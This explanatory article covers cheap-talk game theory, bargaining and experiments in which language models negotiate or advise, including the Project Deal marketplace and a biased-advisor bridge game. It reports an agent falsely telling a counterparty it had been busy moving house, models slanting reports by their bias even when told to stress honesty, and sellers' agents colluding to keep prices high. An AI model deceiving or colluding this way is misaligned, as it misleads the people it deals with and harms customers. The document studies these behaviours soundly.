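# Language agents that talk and act strategically: cheap talk, negotiation and design

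## What kinds of agent and what kinds of message are at issue?

A language agent is a program built on a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that sends messages to other parties and chooses actions with consequences. Some of these agents now haggle, shop and coordinate for people. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has long covered communication between parties whose interests partly conflict. Researchers studying strategic language agents compare that theory with experiments on how the models talk and act, and look for designs that work when the talk is misleading.

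*Project Deal* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contains a good example. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would sell and buy. The researchers turned each person's answers into a system prompt for their agent, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The agents then traded on the company's chat platform without consulting their humans. One employee, Rowan, had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. It posted that it wanted any kind of bike and had up to $100 to spend. Another employee, Celine, had an agent that offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of some care for around $75. Rowan's agent pleaded poverty, brought up the tires and the latch, and proposed $55. Celine's agent suggested $65, and Rowan's agent accepted.

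Only the proposal of $55, the counterproposal of $65 and the acceptance directly decided who got what. A refusal would have done so too, since either agent could have walked away at any point. The mention of holes in the cowboy's boots could have affected the outcome only by changing what Celine's agent believed and therefore did next. That plea of poverty also fit poorly with the $100 that the same agent had just advertised. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a 2026 paper on bargaining in supply chains, makes the same distinction, noting that once a firm lets an agent bargain for it, the agent's offers, concessions and acceptances directly fix the terms of the contract.

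Experimenters often build the separation between message and move into the procedure. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had two agents each write a one-sentence message, revealed both messages at once, and then asked each agent for a move, A or B. Only the moves determined the score, and neither agent had to do what its message had announced.

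### Agents and principals

A language model alone only produces text. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes a larger system that has the model at its core, adds memory and a repeated decision cycle, and takes external actions such as controlling a robot, navigating a website or communicating with a person. This scheme groups talking with other external actions, but for strategic questions it helps to treat talk separately, because a sentence affects other people very differently from a purchase.

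An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Economists have long used the word, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) lists familiar pairs: shareholders and a board of directors, citizens and their representatives, an employer and an employee. In each pair, the first party delegates an action to the second, and friction arises when the second has reasons to do something else. Rowan and Celine were the principals in the bicycle deal.

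The party an agent bargains for is arguably not its only principal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document Anthropic uses in training to shape its models' behaviour, applies "principals" to Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the end users. Here "principal" means only the party whose interests the agent represents in a given dealing. But as the wider usage suggests, a bargaining agent also carries instructions from people who take no part in the negotiation.

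### Games, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game specifies who the parties are, what each can do, what each knows, and what payoff each receives from every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that is higher the better the outcome is for that party. A strategy is a complete plan of play, including what to say and how to respond to what the others say. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the equivalent definition that each party's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and many games have several equilibria.

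Two small games are common in experiments on language agents. Lorè and colleagues use the same four payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, in both games and change only which outcome earns which payoff. Each cell in the tables below gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Other plays A (cooperate) | Other plays B (defect) |
|---|---|---|
| **Play A (cooperate)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
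| **Play B (defect)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The 5 is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, and the 0 is what the cooperator, the "sucker", gets. Against a partner who plays A, B earns 5 and A earns 3. Against a partner who plays B, B earns 1 and A earns nothing. So in a single round B is better whatever the partner does, and the only equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would prefer the 3 they could have had. Talk has little to work with here. Suppose the partner promises to cooperate and the promise is entirely believable: the best reply is still to defect. (Repetition complicates this, since a player can punish today's defection tomorrow.)

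**Stag Hunt**

| | Other plays A (stag) | Other plays B (hare) |
|---|---|---|
| **Play A (stag)** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Play B (hare)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The name comes from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Now the best reply to A is A, for 5 instead of 3, and the best reply to B is B, for 1 instead of 0. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to hunt stag (A), and another for both to hunt hare (B). A hunter's best choice depends on how likely the partner seems to play A. If the hunter puts that probability at p, playing A earns 5p on average, while playing B earns 3p + 1(1 − p), or 2p + 1. The two are equal when p is one third, so the hunter should choose hare if p is lower and stag if it is higher. A message that moves the listener's estimate across that threshold changes the listener's best move, which no message can do in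 the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The theory of cheap talk addresses whether the listener has good reason to change the estimate.

### What each side knows, and what a deal is worth

Both players can see both tables. In most dealings, though, one party knows something the others do not. Game theorists call this private information the party's type. Celine, for example, knows how the folding bike rides, and Rowan knows how badly a bike is needed.

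In bargaining, the most valuable piece of private information is usually the reservation price, the worst price at which a party still prefers a deal to no deal. Suppose the seller of the folding bike would accept no less than $40 and the buyer would pay no more than $90. The surplus, the total gain from a deal, is the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's, or $50. At a price of $65, each side gains $25. At $55, the buyer gains $35 and the seller $15. The price divides the surplus without changing its size, and if the two fail to agree, they lose the whole $50. If the seller's reservation price were $95, there would be no surplus, and both would be right to walk away.

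These figures also show why bargainers misstate their limits. A buyer who convinces the seller that $60 is the limit will pay $60 or less and keep at least $30 of the $50. But if the seller is also bluffing, insisting on at least $70, and neither backs down, they lose a deal that both wanted. For this reason, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares agents with the equilibrium of a bargaining game. The comparison distinguishes agents that create value from those that give it to their counterparty, or destroy it by delaying or by accepting terms worse than no deal.

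Every participant had a $100 budget, and Rowan's "up to $100" may have only restated it, so the figure shouldn't be read as a reservation price for that particular bike. Still, it gave Celine's agent information that a shrewd human buyer would have withheld.

### Five kinds of message

| Kind of message | Example from a bicycle sale | Why a listener might believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap talk**: costs nothing to send, binds no one, and no one can check it | "I can collect it on Saturday." | The speaker would also lose if the listener acted on a falsehood. |
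| **Costly signal**: would cost a liar more than it costs an honest sender | The seller offers free repairs for six months. | Repairs cost little on a sound bike and a lot on a bad one. |
| **Checkable disclosure**: evidence that the listener can verify | A test ride, or a shop's receipt for new tires. | A seller without the facts could not produce the evidence. |
| **Message under a policy announced in advance**: a report made by a rule that the sender fixed publicly before learning the facts | A marketplace puts an "inspected" badge on every bike that passes a published brake test. | The listener knows the rule, and the sender cannot bend it after seeing the result. |
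| **Binding offer**: commits its maker if accepted | "$65 and it's yours." | The listener can hold the speaker to it by saying yes. |

The definition of cheap talk goes back to the 1980s, when Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, used the term for communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Such talk has no direct effect on payoffs, but it can affect them through people's responses. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call it a verbal confusion to conclude from the word "cheap" that the talk is worthless. A misinformed listener makes mistakes, and where interests are close enough, those mistakes hurt the speaker too. For example, a buyer has nothing to gain by naming the wrong day for collection. But rich and poor buyers alike would gain if the seller believed they were poor, so a careful seller should learn nothing from a buyer's claim to be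 poor.

Sobel's examples of costly signals include degrees and warranties. A degree can show ability even if the studies taught nothing useful, as long as able students find it easier to get one. Disclosure instead provides evidence, which can be genuine and still settle only part of a question. In Sobel's example, a pianist who plays well proves a skill of at least that level, but no performance can prove that the skill goes no higher, because the pianist might have played below their ability on purpose.

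*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example of an announced policy. A prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the law then requires a full and honest report of the results. The judge can trust the report, but knows that the prosecutor chose the investigation to win convictions and has to allow for that slant.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, connect several of these by asking whether information is verifiable, so that the sender can stay silent but not misreport, and how firmly the sender is committed to a way of reporting chosen before learning the facts. Without commitment, unverifiable information gives cheap talk and verifiable information gives disclosure. Full commitment with unverifiable information gives the prosecutor's problem. Their model treats commitment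 as a matter of degree, measured by the probability that the sender gets no chance to revise the plan. That seems the realistic way to think about software agents, because their operators can usually rewrite the instructions at short notice.

Something outside the conversation, usually the law, has to make an offer binding. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting as a template for states to enact. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed the automated system's actions. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the system's actions count as those of the person who uses it, even if the outcome was unexpected. An optional article protects a party whose system acted in a way the party could not reasonably have foreseen, if the other side knew or should have known this. The Code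 of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* already lets two electronic agents form a contract with each other, though a court may grant relief for fraud or electronic mistake.

Actual messages mix these kinds. The free repairs in the table are both a costly signal and a promise that a court might enforce. The opening price from Celine's agent, "somewhere around $75 but open to talking it through", includes a number and looks like an offer, but it is cheap talk because it commits no one to anything.

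### What language models change

Most of the theory so far is decades old, and none of it requires a computer. Language models complicate it in a few places, starting with what a message can be. Sobel notes that in the basic theoretical model, messages get their meaning only from how they are used in equilibrium. A language agent uses English words that already have ordinary meanings, and can produce a plea, a threat, a joke or an invented life story with almost no effort. In Project Deal, one employee's agent was arranging a free day out with the employee's dog when it apologised for a slow reply, falsely claiming that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human online. Liars in game theory lie for gain, but it is hard to see what anyone gained from this falsehood, so a listener who considered only what the speaker would gain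 from being believed would not have caught it.

An agent's payoffs are also less certain. An experimenter can write the Stag Hunt payoffs into a prompt, but the agent's behaviour depends on both the prompt and its training. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 shopping experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which stronger adherence to a model's earlier alignment training could override the immediate user's preferences. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compared play of the Prisoner's Dilemma in English and Vietnamese and found that models often reversed their behaviour when the language changed, even though the payoffs, and therefore the game, were the same. When an agent departs from equilibrium, it may have reasoned badly, or it may be pursuing something other than the stated payoffs, and its moves alone will often not reveal which.

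Training for helpfulness creates a difficulty for agents that bargain. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) argues that the objectives behind general-purpose assistants do not match what representing someone requires, which is to disclose selectively, hold to a reservation price, and refuse or prolong a negotiation when agreement would sacrifice the principal's interests. For example, an assistant that answers every question fully would be a poor choice for negotiating with a car dealer, because it would reveal the buyer's highest acceptable price if asked.

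The agent also speaks for somebody who may never read the conversation. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for different users. Each knows its own user's wishes, such as a beach nearby or good public transport, and one might give way in return for a payment that it can spend on a request its user cares about more. The exchange depends on what the assistants disclose about their users and whether they rank those wishes correctly. This scenario is becoming less hypothetical. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes AI providers launching purchase features with established retailers, using new payment protocols for agents.

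Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that even perfectly loyal agents can end up in conflict if the people they serve have diverging interests. They distinguish conflict from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate where outsiders need them to compete. For example, two sellers' agents that agree to keep prices high may serve the sellers very well while customers pay more.

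## When can talk that costs nothing and binds no one carry information?

Cheap talk can carry information when speakers who know different things also want different responses. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a hypothetical job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco, that has two jobs to offer. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. In one version, she would find the undemanding job boring if her ability were high and the demanding job stressful if it were low, so she tells the truth and Rayco has good reason to believe her. In another version, the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily check how well she does it, so Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She would say her ability is high in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

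Many advisers want the listener to be roughly right, but biased in the adviser's favour. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such an adviser can convey.

### Advice from a biased sender

Suppose a city engineer knows what share s of a repair fund a bridge needs. The treasurer knows only that s is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The engineer (the sender) sends a message, and the treasurer (the receiver) then chooses an amount a to spend. The treasurer's loss is (a − s)², which is smallest when spending matches need. The engineer's loss is (a − s − b)², so she would like spending to exceed need by b. Both of them know b, her bias. The message is cheap talk because it appears in neither loss.

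The engineer can't credibly report an exact figure. If the treasurer took the number at face value, the engineer would add b to it. If the treasurer then subtracted b, the engineer would add 2b, and so on. But talk can still be useful because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, a message doesn't have to be precise to be meaningful. If the treasurer distinguishes only a few messages, such as "low" and "high", even the smallest exaggeration available to the engineer may be larger than she wants.

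Crawford and Sobel proved that, in equilibrium, the sender in this kind of game divides the range into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the state is in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original existence proof and supplies a correct one, so the theorem still holds. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which uses the game to test language models, gives a short, full derivation for the bridge version.

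On learning that s is in a certain interval, the treasurer does best to spend the midpoint. Now take an engineer whose s falls exactly on the boundary t between two intervals. If she strictly preferred the upper message, engineers just below the boundary would prefer it too, and they would send it, so the boundary would be in the wrong place. She must therefore be indifferent, which means that her ideal amount, t + b, is halfway between the two amounts the treasurer might spend. Let the interval below t have length L and the one above it length M. The two amounts are t − L/2 and t + M/2, and the point halfway between them is t + (M − L)/4. Setting this equal to t + b gives

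M = L + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so talk is more precise at the low end. This makes sense because someone who wants more money is easier to believe when she asks for little.

The same rule limits the number of intervals. If there are N of them and the lowest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2bN(N − 1), and this sum must equal 1. The lowest interval has a positive length only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest N that satisfies this is

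N = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

There can be up to seven intervals when the bias is 0.01, four when it is 0.04, and three when it is 0.08. Once the bias reaches 0.25, only one interval is left, so the engineer's message carries no information. A sender who tells the receiver more than the largest N allows is over-revealing, because no cheap-talk equilibrium can sustain that much disclosure.

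### A worked case: b = 0.12

Here 4b is 0.48, and the formula allows two intervals. The lower one has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the upper one has length 0.74. The treasurer spends 0.13 after hearing "low" and 0.63 after hearing "high". An engineer whose bridge needs exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both amounts, so she is indifferent between the two messages. If the bridge needs 0.20, she wants 0.32, and "low" gets her closer. If it needs 0.30, she wants 0.42, and "high" gets her closer.

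Within an interval of length L, the treasurer's average squared error is L²/12, and s falls in that interval with probability L. The treasurer's expected loss is therefore (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. The table compares this with babbling, where the treasurer ignores the engineer and always spends 0.5, and with full honesty, where the engineer always tells the exact truth and the treasurer believes it.

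| | Treasurer's expected loss | Engineer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Babbling** | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |
| **Two intervals** | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| **Full truth** | 0 | 0.0144 |

In every row the engineer loses b² = 0.0144 more than the treasurer. The treasurer knows about the bias and allows for it, so spending equals need on average however the engineer talks. Slanting her messages therefore gains the engineer nothing on average and only makes the treasurer's errors larger, which hurts her too.

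So before she inspects the bridge, the engineer would willingly commit to complete honesty, which would cut her expected loss by about 70 percent and the treasurer's to zero. But once she has inspected it, she could exploit a treasurer who believed exact figures. If the bridge needed 0.40, she could report 0.52 and get what she wanted. The treasurer foresees this, so won't believe exact figures. Both would gain if she could bind herself to honesty in advance, but she can't do that through cheap talk, which is by definition not binding.

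Crawford and Sobel show more generally that, under some further assumptions, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the sender learns the state. Once the sender knows the state, she may prefer one with fewer. For example, the engineer whose bridge needs 0.40 would like 0.52 but gets 0.63 in the two-interval equilibrium. She would be better off if the treasurer ignored engineers and spent 0.50.

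### Why babbling never goes away

The game with the two-interval equilibrium also has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has one. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender loses nothing by talking at random, and if the sender talks at random, the receiver is right to ignore her. Sobel notes that this is true even if the two have identical interests. Sally and Rayco's game therefore has a babbling equilibrium even in the happy version of their story.

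The choice of words doesn't matter in the theory either. Farrell and Rabin observe that Sally could just as well say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, as long as Rayco understood the code.

To predict which equilibrium will occur when signals are costly, economists usually ask what a receiver should infer from a message that no one was supposed to send. This doesn't help with cheap talk, because senders can use every available message at no cost, leaving none unexpected. Farrell suggested relying on the ordinary meaning of words instead. If a sender makes a new claim about her type, and exactly the types it describes would gain if the receiver believed it, then the receiver should believe it. An equilibrium that such a claim would upset is not a sensible prediction. But Sobel reports that in leading examples of the basic game, no equilibrium passes this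 test. With b = 0.12, for instance, engineers whose bridges need more than about 0.59 would gain if the treasurer believed "it needs at least 0.59", and no other engineers would, so even the two-interval equilibrium fails.

A milder condition, which Sobel studied with Chen and Kartik, requires only that the sender with the lowest state does at least as well as she would if the receiver knew that state. In the bridge game, an engineer whose bridge needs nothing would like 0.12. She would get 0 if the treasurer knew the truth and gets 0.5 under babbling, which is further from what she wants, so babbling fails the condition. With two intervals she gets 0.13, which is nearly ideal for her. Under a regularity assumption that the bridge game meets, only the equilibrium with the most intervals satisfies the condition. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) provides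 some independent support. It gives the sender an additional channel on which misreporting lowers her payoff, then makes that penalty very small. The condition holds in the limit of games modified in ways like this, as the modification shrinks to nothing.

Outside this model, though, it isn't always safe to expect talk to convey as much information as possible. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and Rayco would hire her as a well-paid manager if it didn't know. In one equilibrium she gives the information away before she is hired, but only because Rayco interprets everything she might say, including "I won't tell you", as naming one task or the other. Interpreting her that way is logically consistent but rather silly. Farrell and Rabin think people start from the literal meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them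 to believe it. This seems right, but it is a claim about people and their languages that doesn't follow from the definition of equilibrium.

### Promises about what one will do

So far the speaker has been describing a fact that was settled before she spoke. A plan is different, because being believed can change whether she carries it out. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests to a statement such as "I will play A". It is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the speaker's best move is to do what she said. It is *self-signalling* if she wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not when it is false.

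| Statement | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to the noodle bar", to a friend who wants to eat together | Yes | Yes |
| "I will play A" in the Stag Hunt | Yes | No |
| "I will play A" in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma | No | No |

The dinner plan passes both tests, so there is little reason to doubt it. The Stag Hunt, with the payoffs given earlier, is harder. The statement "I will play A" is self-committing, because if the listener believes it and hunts stag, the speaker does best by hunting stag too, earning 5 instead of 3. But a speaker who has already decided to hunt hare would also like the listener to believe it, because her payoff rises from 1 to 3 if the listener hunts stag.

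The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this second fact makes the message uninformative. The speaker wants her partner to play A whatever she plans to do herself, so she will say "I will play A" in either case. Farrell and Rabin concede that the argument has force but suspect that talk would still help a good deal in getting both hunters to choose the stag.

As before, the listener needs to be at least one third sure that the speaker will hunt stag (play A). Suppose the listener starts out one fifth sure, and so would hunt hare. Everyone who plans to hunt stag says so. If everyone who plans to hunt hare also claims to be hunting stag, the listener stays at one fifth, as Aumann claimed. If only half of the hare hunters lie, the estimate rises to exactly one third, and stag becomes as good a choice as hare. If fewer than half lie, stag is the better choice. In Aumann's own example,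 the payoffs are 9 for two stag hunters, 8 for a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag, 7 for two hare hunters and 0 for a lone stag hunter, so the listener needs to be seven eighths sure. The logical objection is the same in both games, but it takes much less honesty to change the listener's choice in the first.

In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, talk should change nothing, because a player does best by defecting even if she believes her partner's promise to cooperate. The promise also fails both tests. A player who plans to defect still wants her partner to believe "I will play A", because the partner's cooperation raises her payoff from 1 to 5. Being believed also gives her no reason to keep her word. Real people often behave differently. Farrell and Rabin explain that, for moderate stakes, many people seem to enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake, which makes their game closer to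 a Stag Hunt.

### What repetition and longer conversations add

Repetition can also turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into something closer to a Stag Hunt. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability q, and a player announces, "I'll cooperate until you defect, and then I'll defect for good." If both follow this plan, each earns 3 a round. A player who breaks it gets 5 once and then 1 a round. Players do at least as well by keeping to the plan if q is at least one half, so the announcement is then self-committing. It still isn't self-signalling, because someone who intends to defect tomorrow also wants her partner to cooperate tomorrow. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about two firms, one of which says to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." They add that antitrust law discourages such talk between competitors and that experiments generally support the suspicion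 behind it.

Talk can also carry information when the listener has a record of the speaker's past statements. Lorè and colleagues trace this idea to a 1985 paper by Joel Sobel. In his model, the listener doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy, and judges her by how accurate her earlier advice was. This gives even an enemy a reason to be honest for a while. Suppose she gains 2 from every dealing in which the listener trusts her, and could gain 10 from one well-timed lie that would end the trust. She tells the truth with ten dealings left, when the trust is worth 20, but lies with four left, when it is worth 8. A record of accurate advice is therefore good evidence about an adviser's next statement only if lying was about as tempting in the past as it is now.

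Sobel cites Aumann and Hart (2003) for the result that extra rounds of talk enlarge the set of equilibrium outcomes. Part of the reason is that two people can use talk to simulate a fair coin toss. Suppose a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match. Each says "odd" or "even" at the same moment. They go to the opera if the words match and to the boxing if they differ. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't change the fifty-fifty odds. In a long conversation, the parties can alternate between such lotteries and partial disclosures, so that what one reveals next depends on how the last toss came out. This makes possible some bargains that a single message could not support, though babbling is still an equilibrium however long they talk.

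A sender can sometimes rank two quantities credibly even if the receiver would believe nothing she said about either one separately. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that gives conditions for this. For example, an engineer who would inflate every figure might still be believed when she says that one bridge needs more than another.

### What people do in the laboratory

People are more truthful than all this suggests. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) had students, mostly UCLA undergraduates, play a simplified version of the bridge game for money. The computer drew a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, and the sender earned most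 if the action exceeded it by a bias that both players knew. No two students played each other more than once, so they had no reputation to protect.

The researchers compared the students' behaviour with the most informative equilibrium for each bias. They measured information with correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Secret number and message: theory / actual | Message and action: theory / actual | Secret number and action: theory / actual |
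|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Full truth | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | "1 or 3" against "5, 7 or 9" | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | "1" against everything else | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | Babbling | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, every actual correlation falls as the bias grows. But for all biases above 0.5, the messages matched the secret numbers more closely than in equilibrium, which experimenters call over-communication. The last column is the best check on this, because the predictions that involve messages depend on Cai and Wang's convention of treating a vague message such as "1 or 3" as a random choice between the two numbers. By that check, the actions reflected more information than the theory predicts only when the bias was 4.

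That case covers 580 plays. The receiver should have ignored every message and chosen 5. Senders said "9" in 332 of the plays, as one would expect from people who want a high action. But when they said "1", the secret number was 1 in 61 percent of cases. Receivers relied on the messages somewhat too heavily. After a "9" they chose 6.6 on average, although the average secret number was 6.0. They earned about 66 points a round instead of the 72 they would have earned by ignoring the messages, while senders gained about 7. A session of 31 rounds showed no clear movement toward equilibrium. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, later found similar over-communication among students in Taiwan.

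One explanation is that people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* belongs to a line of theory that builds this dislike into the sender's payoffs. Even a modest dislike can change the outcome completely. Suppose that a report which misses the truth by x lowers the engineer's payoff by a further kx², and that s has no upper limit. In one equilibrium, she always overstates the need by b/k, and the treasurer subtracts b/k and learns the exact truth. The engineer gains nothing from exaggerating, but she would do worse if she stopped, because the treasurer would still subtract b/k. Evidence for this dislike includes a 2005 experiment by Gneezy, in which people passed up a profitable choice more often when it required a lie than when it led to the same payoffs without one. Farrell and Rabin give a similar interpretation of a bargaining experiment in which people who could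 talk realised more of the possible gains than theory allows.

The other explanation is that people reason only a step or two ahead. Cai and Wang start from a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes it. A slightly more sophisticated sender expects to meet this receiver, and reports the number she would like him to choose. A receiver who expects *that* sender subtracts the bias from whatever he hears, and more sophisticated types continue this pattern. About three quarters of the students fit one of these types. The messages also show signs of the second kind of sender. With a bias of 4, a sender who sees a 1 would like the receiver to choose 5. Of the 80 messages that said "5", 35 came from senders who had seen a 1, and only 23 from senders who had seen a 5. But a model in which players have correct beliefs and make random mistakes also fits the data fairly well, so these results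 alone don't settle the matter.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tried to separate the two explanations. In their main game the sender sees one of two colours, blue or green, and a sender who sees green gains by claiming blue if the receiver believes it. In the only equilibrium outcome, the receiver ignores the message and takes a safe option worth 50 to each player. The researchers paired players into teams and had teammates exchange opinions on how to play, which revealed what they expected of their opponents. Each player also did a reporting task with no opponent, to measure plain honesty. In each round of the game, players knew whether their opponent's pay depended on it.

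Senders again told the truth more often than equilibrium predicts. But their honesty in the solo task poorly predicted their honesty in the game, and players showed no sign of being more considerate when their opponent's money was at stake. The great majority of senders chose the best reply to what they expected the receiver to do, but those expectations usually differed from equilibrium behaviour. These results favour limited reasoning as the explanation for the extra truth-telling, at least in a game this simple.

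How often people's messages are true is a poor measure of their honesty. Lafky and colleagues mention a 2009 experiment by Sutter in which a significant share of senders told the literal truth because they expected the receiver to disbelieve it.

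## Do language models give advice the way cheap-talk theory predicts?

Language models reveal far more to a receiver than cheap-talk theory predicts, but they also exaggerate. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the engineer's role in an abstract version of the bridge game. The models usually reported the true number plus their own bias, so a receiver who knew the bias could have subtracted it to get the true number.

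### Eight models in the engineer's seat

Each prompt gave a model the state s (a number from 0 to 1, to six decimal places), its bias b and its payoff rule, and asked for one short message with no explanation. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. One version of the prompt only stated the payoffs, a second told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third told it that accurate and honest communication was important. Every combination of model, bias and prompt used the same 200 randomly drawn states.

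The researchers planned 12,000 calls to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3), which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models and some extra prompts brought the total to 39,569 calls. The researchers left Llama out of the pooled results because it broke the required format in 16.4 percent of its messages.

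A statistical program took the place of a receiver. It learned from the logs which states went with which messages, and chose the action that a well-informed receiver would choose. The researchers sorted the states and the actions into 20 equal bins and calculated their mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. They scaled this so that 1 means full revelation and 0 means babbling.

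| Bias | Information in the most informative equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models' messages become less informative as the bias grows, as theory predicts, but the decline is shallow. With a bias of 0.12, the messages carry about 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. It made almost no difference whether the prompt told a model to maximise its payoff or stressed honesty.

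Most of the messages were bare numbers, and on average they equalled s + b. With a bias of 0.01, for example, 99.5 percent of them were within 0.002 of s + 0.01. These figures pool the three prompts, so the models added their bias even when the prompt stressed honesty. At larger biases, some of the information loss may occur because the receiver's action can't exceed 1. A sender with a bias of 0.12 may just say "1" for any state above 0.88.

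### What the exaggeration earns

Suppose an engineer with a bias of 0.12 always reports s + 0.12. If her bridge needs 0.40, she says 0.52. If the treasurer subtracts the bias, the treasurer spends 0.40, which is ideal for the treasurer but 0.12 less than the engineer wants. If the treasurer believes the report, the treasurer spends 0.52, which is the amount the engineer wants but 0.12 too much for the treasurer. In each case, the one who doesn't get their ideal amount loses 0.12², or 0.0144.

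| | Treasurer's loss | Engineer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineer reports s + 0.12, treasurer subtracts 0.12** | 0 | 0.0144 |
| **Engineer reports s + 0.12, treasurer believes the number** | 0.0144 | 0 |
| **Two-interval equilibrium** | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |

(The face-value figures apply to states up to 0.88. Because actions stop at 1, the averages over all states are 0.0132 for the treasurer and 0.0006 for the engineer.)

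Both parties do better in the first two rows than in equilibrium. Neither row is an equilibrium, though, because the engineer would respond to the subtraction by exaggerating more, and the treasurer would respond to the exaggeration by subtracting.

The engineer would gain nothing by exaggerating more, because the study's statistical receiver learns from the messages she sends. If she always added 0.24, it would learn to subtract 0.24. Her best strategy is to reveal everything, which gives her a loss of 0.0144. The models' median loss at this bias was 0.0163.

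The models therefore did nearly as well as possible against this receiver. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show what the models would do where being vague would help them. The receiver in effect knows the sender's reporting rule, so the sender is in much the same position as one who has announced a policy in advance.

### Ability and inclination

The researchers also tested whether the models could state the equilibrium when asked. They told each model how many intervals the equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries fall. They then gave it a number that was two too high, so that no such equilibrium exists at any bias in the study. A model could notice the mistake if it calculated the boundaries instead of simply complying. The ranges below cover the four positive biases.

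| Model | Stated a correct interval, given the right number | Stated a correct interval anyway, given the impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| **Kimi-K3** | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| **The four non-reasoning models** | Under 1% | 0% |

The reasoning models can clearly produce the right intervals with this help, but they may have remembered the boundary formula instead of working it out, since it is standard and probably appears in their training data. Only Gemini sometimes overrode the impossible instruction. GPT-5.5 tended to comply with labels such as "Interval 9", which suggests it might produce a plausible set of intervals for any number it received.

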